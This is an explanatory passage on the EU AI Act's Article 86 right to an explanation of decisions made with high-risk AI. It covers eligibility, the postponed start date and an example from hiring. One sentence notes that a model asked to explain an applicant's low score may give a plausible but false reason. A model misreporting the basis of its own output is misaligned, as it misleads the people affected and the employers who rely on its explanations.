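- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Systems for critical infrastructure are also on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
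- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease isn't covered, because nobody has used the answer to make a decision about her.

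Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect that July and postponed the high-risk duties. For systems on this list, the new date is December 2, 2027. Article 86 is a remedy, not one of those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk under the postponed rules, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before the later date.

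An employer can explain a model's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, without tracing the model's computations. It might say that the model scored applications for relevant experience, that a recruiter read the borderline ones, and that this applicant had two years of experience where the job required five. But that explanation is honest only if experience produced the score. If the employer asks the model why it gave the applicant a low score, the answer may be plausible but false.

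An applicant who hears a false reason may spend three years acquiring experience that would have made no difference. Human recruiters also give false reasons, as the evidence about double standards showed, so she has the same complaint against them.

The employer can avoid much of the problem by using the model only to find the passages about experience in each application. A recruiter could then read them and apply a published standard. She may be slower than the model and no more accurate, but she can give applicants reasons that they can check against their own applications.
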